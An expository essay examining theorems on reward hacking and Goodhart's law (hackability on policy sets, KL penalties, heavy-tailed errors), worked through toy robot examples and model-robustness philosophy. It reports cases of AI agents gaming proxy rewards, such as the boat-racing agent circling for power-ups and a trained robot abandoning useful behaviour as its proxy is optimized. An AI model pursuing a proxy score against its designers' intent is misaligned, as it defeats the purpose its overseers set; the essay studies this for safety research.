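# Do theorems about reward hacking and Goodhart's law survive restricted policies, KL penalties and light-tailed errors?

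## What do these theorems claim, and what does a reader need to know to follow them?

Reward hacking happens when a system that learns by maximizing a numerical reward gets more reward while doing worse at what its designers cared about. In the standard example, which Clark and Amodei described for OpenAI in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing video game ran up a high score by spinning its boat in circles to collect power-ups, without completing the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) both cite this example.

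Goodhart's law, which covers such cases, goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on monetary management in the United Kingdom. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities.

Goodhart's law, as a saying, doesn't specify when a measure fails or how badly. Since 2020, researchers have proved theorems that are more specific. Some of the results are alarming, such as that almost every imperfect reward can be hacked, or that optimizing one leads to disaster for what we actually want. But every theorem depends on assumptions, and real training runs break some of them. The question here is how much cause for alarm remains when they do.

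Three letters recur. True utility, V, is what the designer wants, as a number for each outcome. The proxy reward, U, is the number that the system actually optimizes. The error, X, is the gap between them, so that U = V + X. (Kwa and colleagues use the same letters. Other authors use others, and some write U for true utility, which is worth knowing before opening their papers.)

### Policies and visit counts

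The usual setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, and designers compare policies by their expected return.

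Skalse and colleagues analyze an environment with two states, which is enough to illustrate all of this. The states can be pictured as a kitchen and a hall. A robot starts in either room with equal probability. At every step it chooses which room to be in next, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. The designer wants the robot to stay in the kitchen and work, so V is 1 for each step on which it is in the kitchen and stays there. However, the sensor registers arrivals, so U is 1 for each move from the hall to the kitchen.

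A policy's visit counts are the discounted expected number of times it takes each action in each state. Under the policy "always go to the kitchen", half the runs start in the kitchen and stay there, which gives a count of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 for staying in the kitchen. The other half start in the hall, move to the kitchen, and stay there from the second step on, which gives a count of 1. The average count for staying in the kitchen is therefore 1.5, and the count for moving from the hall is 0.5. The visit counts for the four deterministic policies are as follows.

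| Policy | Kitchen, stay | Kitchen to hall | Hall to kitchen | Hall, stay | Expected V | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the kitchen | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go to the hall | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap rooms every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns need no further simulation. Expected return is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the visit count:

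$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\,U(s,a)$$

where F stands for the visit counts of the policy π. In other words, expected reward is linear in visit counts. Two reward functions are just two lists of weights on the same counts, and a good deal of the theory follows from that one fact.

Linearity also means that averaging two policies' visit counts averages their returns, but averaging their action probabilities can give different visit counts. If the robot tosses a coin once at the start to choose between "always go to the kitchen" and "always go to the hall", its visit counts are the average of those two rows, with 0.75 for staying in the kitchen. If it instead tosses a coin at every step to choose where to go, all four counts are 0.5. A stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, can still reproduce the visit counts from the single toss by staying put with probability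 3/4 in either room.

Now the central definition. A proxy and a true utility are hackable on a set of policies if some change of policy within the set raises one and lowers the other. Formally, there are policies π and π′ in the set with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V].$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. The robot's pair is hackable because switching from "always go to the kitchen" to "swap rooms" raises U from 0.5 to 1 but lowers V from 1.5 to 0. A pair is unhackable in two uninteresting cases. The first is when one of the rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same value, so no change of policy can lower it. The second is when the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order.

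### Staying close to a base policy

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the outcome is the finished text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on human judgments, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model's score is U, which always contains some error because the data are limited and the people judging have biases.

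For that reason developers usually hold the new policy near the base policy, the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance by KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities, taken under the new policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose the base policy gives a certain kind of answer one time in a hundred, and the new policy gives it half the time, with all other answers kept in the same proportions to each other. The divergence is then 0.5 ln 50 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If the new policy instead raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, despite the ten-thousandfold increase. It is small because the divergence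 is an average over the new policy's answers, and the new policy still seldom gives this one.

A KL penalty of weight β changes the training goal to E[U] − β·KL, with both terms computed for the new policy. A large β keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, and as β shrinks towards zero, the proxy reward E[U] comes to dominate the objective.

### Light and heavy tails

A policy can make rare outcomes more likely with a small KL divergence, but this matters only if some of those outcomes have enormous proxy reward. Whether they do depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ goes to infinity for every positive t. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed. Here are three standard distributions and their chances of exceeding the same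 thresholds.

| Threshold | Standard normal | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, tail 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0067 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000045 | 0.001 |
| 100 | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.000001 |

The exponential and Pareto tail probabilities are similar at 5 but differ by a factor of more than 10³⁷ at 100. The normal and the exponential are light-tailed (for the exponential, t = 1/2 already makes the product above go to zero), and the Pareto is heavy-tailed. An exponential value that has passed 10 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of also passing 20, compared with 1 in 8 for a Pareto value. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.

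A language model with a limited text length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and, strictly speaking, no tail. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

### The three claims

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stationary policies are available, a proxy and a true utility are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. To be unhackable, a nontrivial proxy for a nontrivial utility must therefore rank all policies exactly as the utility does, including ties. Hardly any proxy that a person would write down or fit to data meets that standard.

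In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where people value several attributes, resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes. For instance, a platform might optimize advertising revenue and quality of engagement but leave out the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. Under conditions stated in the paper, optimizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually makes true utility arbitrarily low, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

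The third claim concerns the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, but true utility no higher than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also show that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility.

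### Changing one assumption at a time

Population biologists have long had this kind of problem. Their models contain many simplifications known to be false, and it is often unclear whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a core assumption but simplify differently. If they all led to similar results, he called what they had in common a robust theorem.

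He also gave an example of a result that fails the test. The standard equation for a population growing towards a ceiling implies that a high natural growth rate leads to a smaller average population. Adding a single term for predation from outside can reverse this, so Levins concluded that nobody could assert the first result as a biological fact.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned the idea into a procedure. The modeler looks for a result common to a varied group of models, finds the structure that produces it in each, interprets that structure as a claim about the world, and then looks for conditions under which the structure no longer produces the result. His example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of average predators to average prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators,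 and b is the rate at which captured prey become new predators. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become more numerous relative to predators. Adding a limit K on how many prey the environment can support changes the ratio to rb/m − r/(aK), where a is the rate of capture, and the pesticide still lowers it. That prediction is therefore robust, but the first model's endless regular oscillations are an artifact, because they disappear when the limit is added.

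Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence. As Weisberg reconstructs the argument, if we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement establishes nothing. Modelers turn to robustness analysis precisely when all their models are idealized.

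Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a model is rarely just true or false. It combines a core C, which may well be true, with convenient extra assumptions that vary between models, A₁ in one and A₂ in the next. If C implies the result when combined with every possible alternative, then C implies it alone. If the list of alternatives is incomplete, a wider range still gives more confidence. Weisberg concedes more to the critics. He holds that robustness analysis identifies hypotheses worth believing, but that their support comes from past success in describing systems of that kind with the same kind of mathematics. The philosopher Lehtinen also grants that deriving a result from several sets of assumptions collects no new evidence, but points out that other results of the same models may support it indirectly.

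Orzack and Sober seem right on the point that matters most for theorems about proxy rewards. Proofs establish what follows from their assumptions, but only measurement can establish whether a particular reward model has heavy-tailed errors. The three claims above also don't jointly support one conclusion, since they concern different kinds of optimization and have different conclusions. Robustness analysis is more decisive in showing that a conclusion depends on a particular assumption than in showing that it is robust. One altered assumption that reverses the conclusion is enough to show dependence, whereas Levins's list of alternatives will never be complete for something as open-ended as "all possible errors".

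Four assumptions are worth altering. The first is the set of policies allowed. Skalse and colleagues get their strongest result by allowing every stationary policy, and the set of deterministic ones is far smaller. The second is the limit on optimization, which varies in kind as well as strength. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer eventually pushes the proxy as far as it will go, whereas Kwa and colleagues study a penalty on KL divergence. A designer could also cap the divergence at a fixed value or replace KL with a measure that penalizes turning rare outcomes into common ones much more heavily. The third is the tail of the error, on which Kwa and colleagues' results depend. The fourth is whether the error is independent of true utility, so that knowing how good an answer is gives no hint of how far the reward model misjudges it. Kwa and colleagues need independence for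 their reassuring result and say that real reward models seem to violate it.

### A bad policy exists, the best-scoring policy is bad, training finds a bad policy

"Optimizing this proxy is unsafe" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the set of policies contains a bad one, that the policy with the highest proxy reward (less any penalty) is bad, or that training will end in a bad policy. Confusing these meanings makes it easy to misstate how changing an assumption affects a theorem.

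Hackability only requires that certain policies exist, and it is a weak condition because the definition treats U and V symmetrically. A policy with low proxy reward and high true utility is enough to make a pair hackable, even if no learner would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

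The two-room robot shows how a hackable proxy can have a harmless optimum. Suppose its sensor instead gives 1 for each step of staying in the kitchen, as the true utility V does, plus a spurious 0.1 for each step of staying in the hall. "Always go to the hall" then has a proxy reward U of 0.15 and a true utility of 0. Another policy has a 1 in 20 chance, at the start, of settling on "always go to the kitchen" and otherwise swaps rooms forever. Its proxy reward and true utility are both 0.075. Switching from this policy to "always go to the hall" raises U and lowers V, so the pair is hackable. But the policy that maximizes the new proxy is "always go to the kitchen", which also maximizes V.

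Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove what happens as the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. The heavy-tailed result of Kwa and colleagues is again about existence. They say that the bad policies near the base policy are one family of high scorers, not a unique optimum, and that the outcome depends on how training goes. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case true utility could grow too. Their light-tailed result, however, is about the optimal policy.

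Training may not find the policy that maximizes U, because it may stop early or get stuck. Suppose the robot with the original sensor, which registers arrivals in the kitchen, starts with "stay put" and changes its action in one room at a time, keeping a change only if U rises. At first, the only change that raises U is to leave the hall for the kitchen, which takes U from 0 to 0.5 and V from 1 to 1.5. The next change that raises U is to leave the kitchen again, which takes U to 1 and V to 0. Training therefore improves true utility, V, only if it stops after the first change. The second stage, in which further optimization of the proxy lowers true utility, is called overoptimization.

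Experiments with much larger systems sometimes produce the same curve, in which the proxy and true utility rise together until true utility collapses. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxies by hand for nine settings, trained agents on them, and found reward hacking in five.

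## Why can almost every proxy reward be hacked when all policies are allowed?

Skalse and colleagues wanted a condition that would make a proxy safe however the optimizer reached its policy, so they assumed nothing about the path of training. They required only that U and V never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. They were cautious because reinforcement learning is hard to predict. Agents often settle on policies well short of the best, and a better algorithm can change their behavior suddenly. In one case, an agent in the simulated running task Half-Cheetah learned to cartwheel so well that it broke the simulator.

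The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Ties don't count, so a pair can be unhackable even if some changes raise U and leave V unchanged. The definition is also symmetric, because reversing a change that raises U and lowers V gives one that lowers U and raises V. It therefore doesn't matter which of the two is the proxy. Skalse and colleagues considered breaking the symmetry by looking only at sequences of policies along which the proxy rises, but any two policies in conflict form such a sequence if the one with the lower U comes first.

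A designer would like a coarse proxy that ignores some of the distinctions in V but never contradicts them. This would fall between the two uninteresting kinds of unhackable pair, those with equivalent rewards and those with a trivial one. Ordinary functions can be related in this way. In a later summary of the paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse gives the example of ReLU and tanh. ReLU is 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, while tanh is an S-shaped curve that always rises. ReLU treats all negative numbers the same, but whenever it increases, tanh increases too. Rewards can't be related like this when all policies are available, because policies can randomize between outcomes.

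### Three outcomes and a gamble

In one example, a single decision has three possible outcomes, A, B and C. Their true utilities are 3, 2 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 3, 1 and 0.

| Policy | Expected V | Expected U |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 3 | 3 |
| B for certain | 2 | 1 |
| C for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Even gamble on A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both rewards rank A above B and B above C. But switching from B to the gamble raises U from 1 to 1.5 and lowers V from 2 to 1.5, so the pair is hackable.

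The conflict does not require even odds. A gamble that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C, is worth 3p under both rewards. It is worth more than B on U if p is above 1/3 and less than B on V if p is below 2/3, so every p in between produces a conflict. A more accurate proxy narrows this range, but the conflict disappears only when the proxy reward for B is exactly 2. If it were 1.99, a gamble with p = 0.665 would be worth 1.995, which is more than B on U and less than B on V.

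When gambles are available, then, U has to match the spacing of V's values as well as their order. Expected utility theory relies on the same fact, that a person's preferences between gambles determine their utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. ReLU and tanh also rank some gambles differently. A 40% chance of 1 and a 60% chance of −1 is better than a certain 0 under ReLU but worse under tanh, because the gamble is worth 0.4 under ReLU and about −0.15 under tanh, while a certain 0 is worth 0 under both.

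### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The general proof is easiest for non-stationary policies, which can depend on the history as well as the current state. Such a policy can toss a coin once at the start and act on the result for the rest of the run.

If U and V are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy maximizes both. Among the policies with the highest U, one with the highest V does this, because any policy with a higher V would have a lower U, which would make the pair hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy minimizes both.

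Now consider a mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, expected V rises in a straight line from its minimum to its maximum, and so does expected U. Any policy π therefore has the same V as exactly one mixture, say the one with λ = α, and the same U as exactly one mixture, say λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them conflicts with π. When β is the smaller, for instance, the halfway mixture has a higher U than π and a lower V. Since the pair is unhackable, α and β must be equal for every policy:

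$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-U_{\min}}{U_{\max}-U_{\min}}$$

Here the minima and maxima are over all policies. Each policy falls at the same point on the scale from worst to best under both rewards, so the rewards are equivalent.

In the example with three outcomes, A is the best policy and C the worst under both U and V. B is two thirds of the way from C to A under V, and one third of the way under U. The even gamble is the mixture with λ = 1/2.

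A stationary policy has no memory, so it can't toss a coin once and then follow one of two policies depending on the result. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities has a different effect, as in the two-room robot example. If all stationary policies are allowed, one of them always has the same visit counts as the mixture. But if the designer allows only some stationary policies, that one may be excluded, and Skalse and colleagues wanted a result that covered these smaller sets too.

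### A small patch of policies is enough

They prove (Theorem 1) that if a set of stationary policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and nontrivial on the whole set are equivalent on the whole set. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. It makes no other assumption about how actions lead from one state to another.

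A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. A policy for the two-room robot is given by two numbers, the probability of staying in the kitchen and the probability of leaving the hall, so the policies fill a square. A small disc inside the square contains an open set, but a line across the square or a finite collection of points does not.

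The proof first shows that the visit counts of an open set of policies form an open set in a space with the same number of dimensions. The robot has four visit counts, but the visits to each room must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, so only two of the counts are free, as many as the policy has. Every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, so it reaches every state. Dividing the count for an action by the total count for its state then recovers the policy, so different policies have different counts. By invariance of domain, a theorem from topology, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of the same dimension sends open sets to open sets. The visit counts can therefore move a little in any direction that the environment permits, and some policy in the set will produce them.

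Expected reward is linear in the visit counts. Through any point among these visit counts, the surface on which V stays constant is therefore a flat hyperplane (a straight line in two dimensions), and so is the surface on which U stays constant. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the neighborhood into four wedges, and in one of them U is higher and V is lower than at the chosen point. Part of that wedge belongs to the policy set, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, the two surfaces must therefore coincide, and U and V must rise on the same side.

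This agreement extends from the patch to the whole policy set. If any two policies in the set have the same V, we can shrink their visit counts towards a point in the patch until both lie inside it. They are still tied on V, because V is linear, so they lie on a common surface and are also tied on U. Undoing the shrinking preserves the tie on U. Every tie under one reward is therefore a tie under the other, and since there are no conflicts, the two rankings are the same.

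The robot example shows that a small change in policy can raise U while lowering V. The robot has the sensor that matches V except for a spurious 0.1 for each step of staying in the hall. If it starts by tossing a fair coin at every step to decide where to go, V is 0.5 and U is 0.55. Raising the probability of staying in the kitchen from 0.5 to 0.51 and lowering the probability of leaving the hall from 0.5 to 0.43 increases U to 0.553 but reduces V to 0.494.

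*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way. The paper is mainly about agents that plan inside a learned simulator of their environment. A simulator's errors are in its transition probabilities, and expected reward isn't linear in those, so the argument from flat surfaces fails. But expected reward is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it can be differentiated. If U and V rise fastest in different directions at some policy, some small step from that policy raises U and lowers V. If the directions agree throughout an open set of policies, the properties of such ratios imply that they agree at all policies and that U and V rank policies identically. For the robot's coin-tossing policy, the slopes of V in the two probabilities are 1.25 and 0.25, and those of U are 1.225 and 0.125. These directions are about 5.5 degrees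 apart, so only about one direction in 66 raises U while lowering V, but the theorem needs only one.

### How close does a proxy have to be?

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Skalse and Abate that two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies alike, if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first change multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second, for rewards that depend on the next state, shifts reward between the possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. The third, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for the starting state's Φ, which no policy can influence.

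If Φ is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, shaping turns the robot's V into a proxy that gives a reward of 0.5 for staying in the kitchen, 0.5 for arriving there and −1 for leaving. Rewarding arrivals was the problem with the robot's original sensor, but here the penalty for leaving offsets the arrival reward, and every policy's return is exactly 0.5 lower than under V.

Proxies equivalent to V are rare. With 100 states and 10 actions, a reward function is a list of 1,000 numbers, but the equivalents of a given V vary in only 101 independent ways, one for the potential of each state and one for the scale. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, in the sense that a proxy with continuous random errors has probability zero of being equivalent to V in all but the smallest environments.

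### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

These conflicts arise even among policies that a competent learner could end up with. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Corollary 2 that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score within some ε of the best, for any ε above 0. It also holds if we consider only policies that take one particular action in each state with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1, as an agent does when it explores only a little. The theorem applies in both cases because each set of policies contains an open set. If an optimal deterministic policy is changed to take a random action rarely enough, it is still nearly optimal and nearly deterministic, and so is every policy close to it.

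The three outcomes illustrate both cases at once. A policy that gives A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time has an expected U of 2.90 and an expected V of 2.95. Replacing the 5% chance of B with an even gamble on A and C raises expected U to 2.925 and lowers expected V to 2.925. Both policies are within 0.1 of the best score and choose A at least 95% of the time. However, the gain in U and the loss in V are only 0.025 each, compared with 0.5 in the original example.

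According to Skalse's summary, the theorem also covers the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Keeping a language model near its starting point therefore won't make its reward model unhackable, though it may make the conflicts smaller.

### The size of the loss and the chance of meeting it

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so Theorem 1 doesn't distinguish a ruinous proxy from one that is wrong in the fourth decimal place. The possible loss depends on the size of the error. Since V = U − X, when a switch raises U, any loss in V is smaller than the rise in the expected error X. For the robot with the spurious hall bonus, the expected error ranges from 0 to 0.15, because no policy has a count above 1.5 for staying in the hall. A switch that raises U can therefore reduce true utility only by less than 0.15, compared with the best policy's 1.5. The original sensor,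 which registers arrivals, also gives a hackable proxy, but there a switch that raises U can lose the full 1.5.

Designers may not be able to assume that the proxy's error is bounded. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

A small distance between the two lists of rewards doesn't mean that they rank policies similarly either. A tiny multiple of V and the same multiple of −V are almost the same list, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues instead propose a family of distances that remove the effects of shaping, redistribution and scale before comparing rewards. They prove that these distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the largest loss of true utility that optimizing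 the proxy could cause. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes a simpler approach for learned simulators. It counts two policies as a conflict only if the true environment and the simulator rank them in opposite orders, each by a margin greater than a chosen ε, on the grounds that small and rare conflicts are unlikely to matter for safety.

The theorem also doesn't determine how likely training is to run into a conflict. For the three outcomes, that probability can be zero. Suppose training starts with a one-third chance of each outcome and changes the probabilities in whatever direction raises U fastest. At first it moves probability to A, mostly from C and a little from B. When C reaches zero, A is at 75% and B at 25%, and expected V has risen from 1.67 to 2.75. Training then moves the rest from B to A, and expected V rises to 3. Steepest ascent on this proxy never lowers true utility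 from any starting point, although the pair is hackable.

The same procedure does go wrong with other rewards. The possible visit counts form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each expected reward is a linear function on it. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), following the steepest ascent of U through this polytope may raise V at first and lower it later, and this becomes more likely the further the path goes. Because V is linear, it can't switch from rising to falling along a straight line, so it can only start to fall where the path meets a face and turns.

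### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and see its symmetry as the main problem. Training is unlikely to find elaborate good behavior that the proxy doesn't reward, so they worry less about that than about simple good behavior. An agent may find simple good behavior early, which leads its designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as training continues. The robot with the original sensor did this when it learned to go to the kitchen and then learned to leave. They suggest that later work should weight each conflict by the probability of encountering it, or ignore conflicts in which the true utilities differ by less than some threshold.

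Laidlaw and colleagues object more bluntly, calling the condition for unhackability "clearly too restrictive". They want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones. Optimizing −V would lower the true utility V, but this would hardly be reward hacking, because −V was never a plausible proxy for V. They also want a threshold, so that an optimized language model with mediocre answers doesn't count as hacking just because some better policy has a lower proxy reward. Their own definition judges a proxy by its correlation with true reward under a base policy.

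The objection seems right for anyone who wants to know which proxies are dangerous, since a test that almost every proxy fails can't distinguish between them. But the strict definition is still useful, because an unhackable proxy is safe under any training procedure, including ones that nobody understands yet. Theorem 1 shows that this kind of safety is essentially unavailable when the policy set contains an open set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as particularly strict and applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the current learned reward. A conflict then means that the optimized policy scores higher than the reference policy on the learned reward but lower on the true one.

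### Can learned rewards be optimized safely?

In their discussion, Skalse and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

The theorem implies the first half of the quoted sentence, at least for the finite environments it covers, but not the second half. The robot with the hall bonus has a hackable proxy, but the policy that maximizes this proxy also maximizes true utility, and no switch that raises the proxy can reduce true utility by as much as a tenth of what is available. Unhackability is sufficient but not necessary for safe optimization. The theorem supports the narrower claim that a learned reward by itself almost never guarantees safety for every course that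 training might take.

To conclude from this that a proxy "cannot be safely optimized", one would also have to show that training tends to find the conflicts and that they do significant harm. Both depend on the reward model and the optimizer. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care, and cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from their results.

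They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values, so reward functions must either encode those values or risk being hacked. This argument has the same gap. A reward for washing dishes conflicts with human values if the robot could wash one plate fewer and do something far more valuable. It also conflicts with them if the robot could wash more plates by flooding the house. Theorem 1 guarantees some conflict but doesn't show whether it is of the second kind, the only kind that should worry the owner.

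Their practical advice still holds. If a reward function can't guarantee that a policy is good, developers have enough reason to test the policy before deploying it.

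## Does restricting the set of policies make a proxy safe?

Theorem 1 covers every policy set that contains an open set, so it may not apply if a designer allows fewer policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, developers must prevent reward hacking by either limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimization. Limiting the policies to a finite set can help, because a proxy can then leave out part of what the designer wants and still never score a worse policy above a better one. But the restriction rarely makes a designer's existing proxy safe, and using a neural network doesn't restrict the policies in the right way.

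### A robot that cleans three rooms

In one of their examples, a household robot chooses which rooms to clean among the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A deterministic policy either cleans or skips each room, so there are eight such policies. The robot's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The designer values the rooms equally, so V = [1, 1, 1], but the proxy U = [1, 1, 0] gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen.

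This pair is unhackable on the eight deterministic policies. If a switch raises U, the robot cleans at least one more of the two rooms that U covers, which adds at least 1 to V. At worst, the robot also stops cleaning the kitchen, which subtracts 1, so V never falls. Yet the proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to V, because cleaning the kitchen raises V and leaves U unchanged. Theorem 1 excludes such coarse but safe proxies when all policies are available.

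| Chance of cleaning attic, bedroom, kitchen | V = [1, 1, 1] | U = [1, 1, 0] | U = [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A proxy that covers only the attic, U = [1, 0, 0], is hackable even on the deterministic policies, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while V ranks them the other way around.

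U = [1, 1, 0] is also hackable if the robot can randomize. Suppose it cleans the attic 50% of the time, the bedroom 40% of the time and the kitchen every time. Switching from this policy to cleaning only the attic raises U from 0.9 to 1 and lowers V from 1.9 to 1.

Much less randomness has the same effect. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 99% of the time, U is 0.99 and V is 1.99. Switching to the attic alone gains 0.01 in U and loses 0.99 in V. The loss is large because the deterministic policies "attic" and "attic and kitchen" have the same U but differ by 1 in V, so even a small chance of skipping the attic under the second policy gives it a lower U than the first. Restricting the robot to deterministic policies therefore protects this proxy only if the restriction is exact. An algorithm that explores by occasionally taking a random action violates the restriction.

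### How much can a proxy leave out?

Skalse and colleagues also consider a proxy that values every room equally. If the true reward is V = [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is U = [1, 1, 1], the pair is unhackable on the deterministic policies, because any two rooms are worth more than any one room and all three are worth more than any two. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (V = 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (V = 3).

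They suggest a rule of thumb that omitting details is safe if all of them together matter less than any detail the proxy keeps. This isn't quite sufficient. Suppose V = [1, 1.5, 0.8] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the proxy U omits only the kitchen. Switching from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning the bedroom alone raises U from 1 to 1.5 but lowers V from 1.8 to 1.5. If the proxy is right about the rooms it covers, the pair is unhackable exactly when the omitted rooms are together worth no more than the smallest nonzero difference in U between any two sets of rooms. Here that difference is the 0.5 between the bedroom and the attic, which is less than the kitchen's value of 0.8.

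The condition becomes very strict as the task grows. In a house with ten equally valuable rooms, a proxy can omit one room and remain unhackable on the deterministic policies, but it can't omit two. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for proxies in general, and say that one has to check every pair of sets of rooms for conflict. With 20 rooms there are about a million sets and 550 billion pairs of sets.

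### Why finite sets always allow some unhackable proxy

Their Theorem 2 generalizes the cleaning robot example. For any V and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is a nontrivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to V but not equivalent to it. The original statement required only that two of the policies have different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this is not enough.

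A set of two policies shows why. A proxy is equivalent to V if it ranks them the same way, trivial if it ties them, and hackable if it reverses them. Adding an even mixture of the two policies doesn't change this, since the mixture's value is halfway between theirs under every reward. The original proof mistakenly counted independent visit counts instead of independent differences between them, and two policies have two visit counts but only one difference. The correction is small, and most interesting policy sets satisfy the extra condition.

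The proof works by turning V gradually into its opposite, −V, and stopping partway. The two-room robot, with its four deterministic policies, makes this easy to picture. Let K, H, S and W be the returns of "always go to the kitchen", "always go to the hall", "stay put" and "swap rooms every step". Under any reward function at all, they satisfy

$$2K + 2H = 3S + W.$$

For example, both sides equal 3 for the original V. The equation holds because the four lists of visit counts lie in a plane, where they form the corners of a quadrilateral. A nontrivial reward corresponds to a direction in this plane and ranks the policies by how far they lie along that direction.

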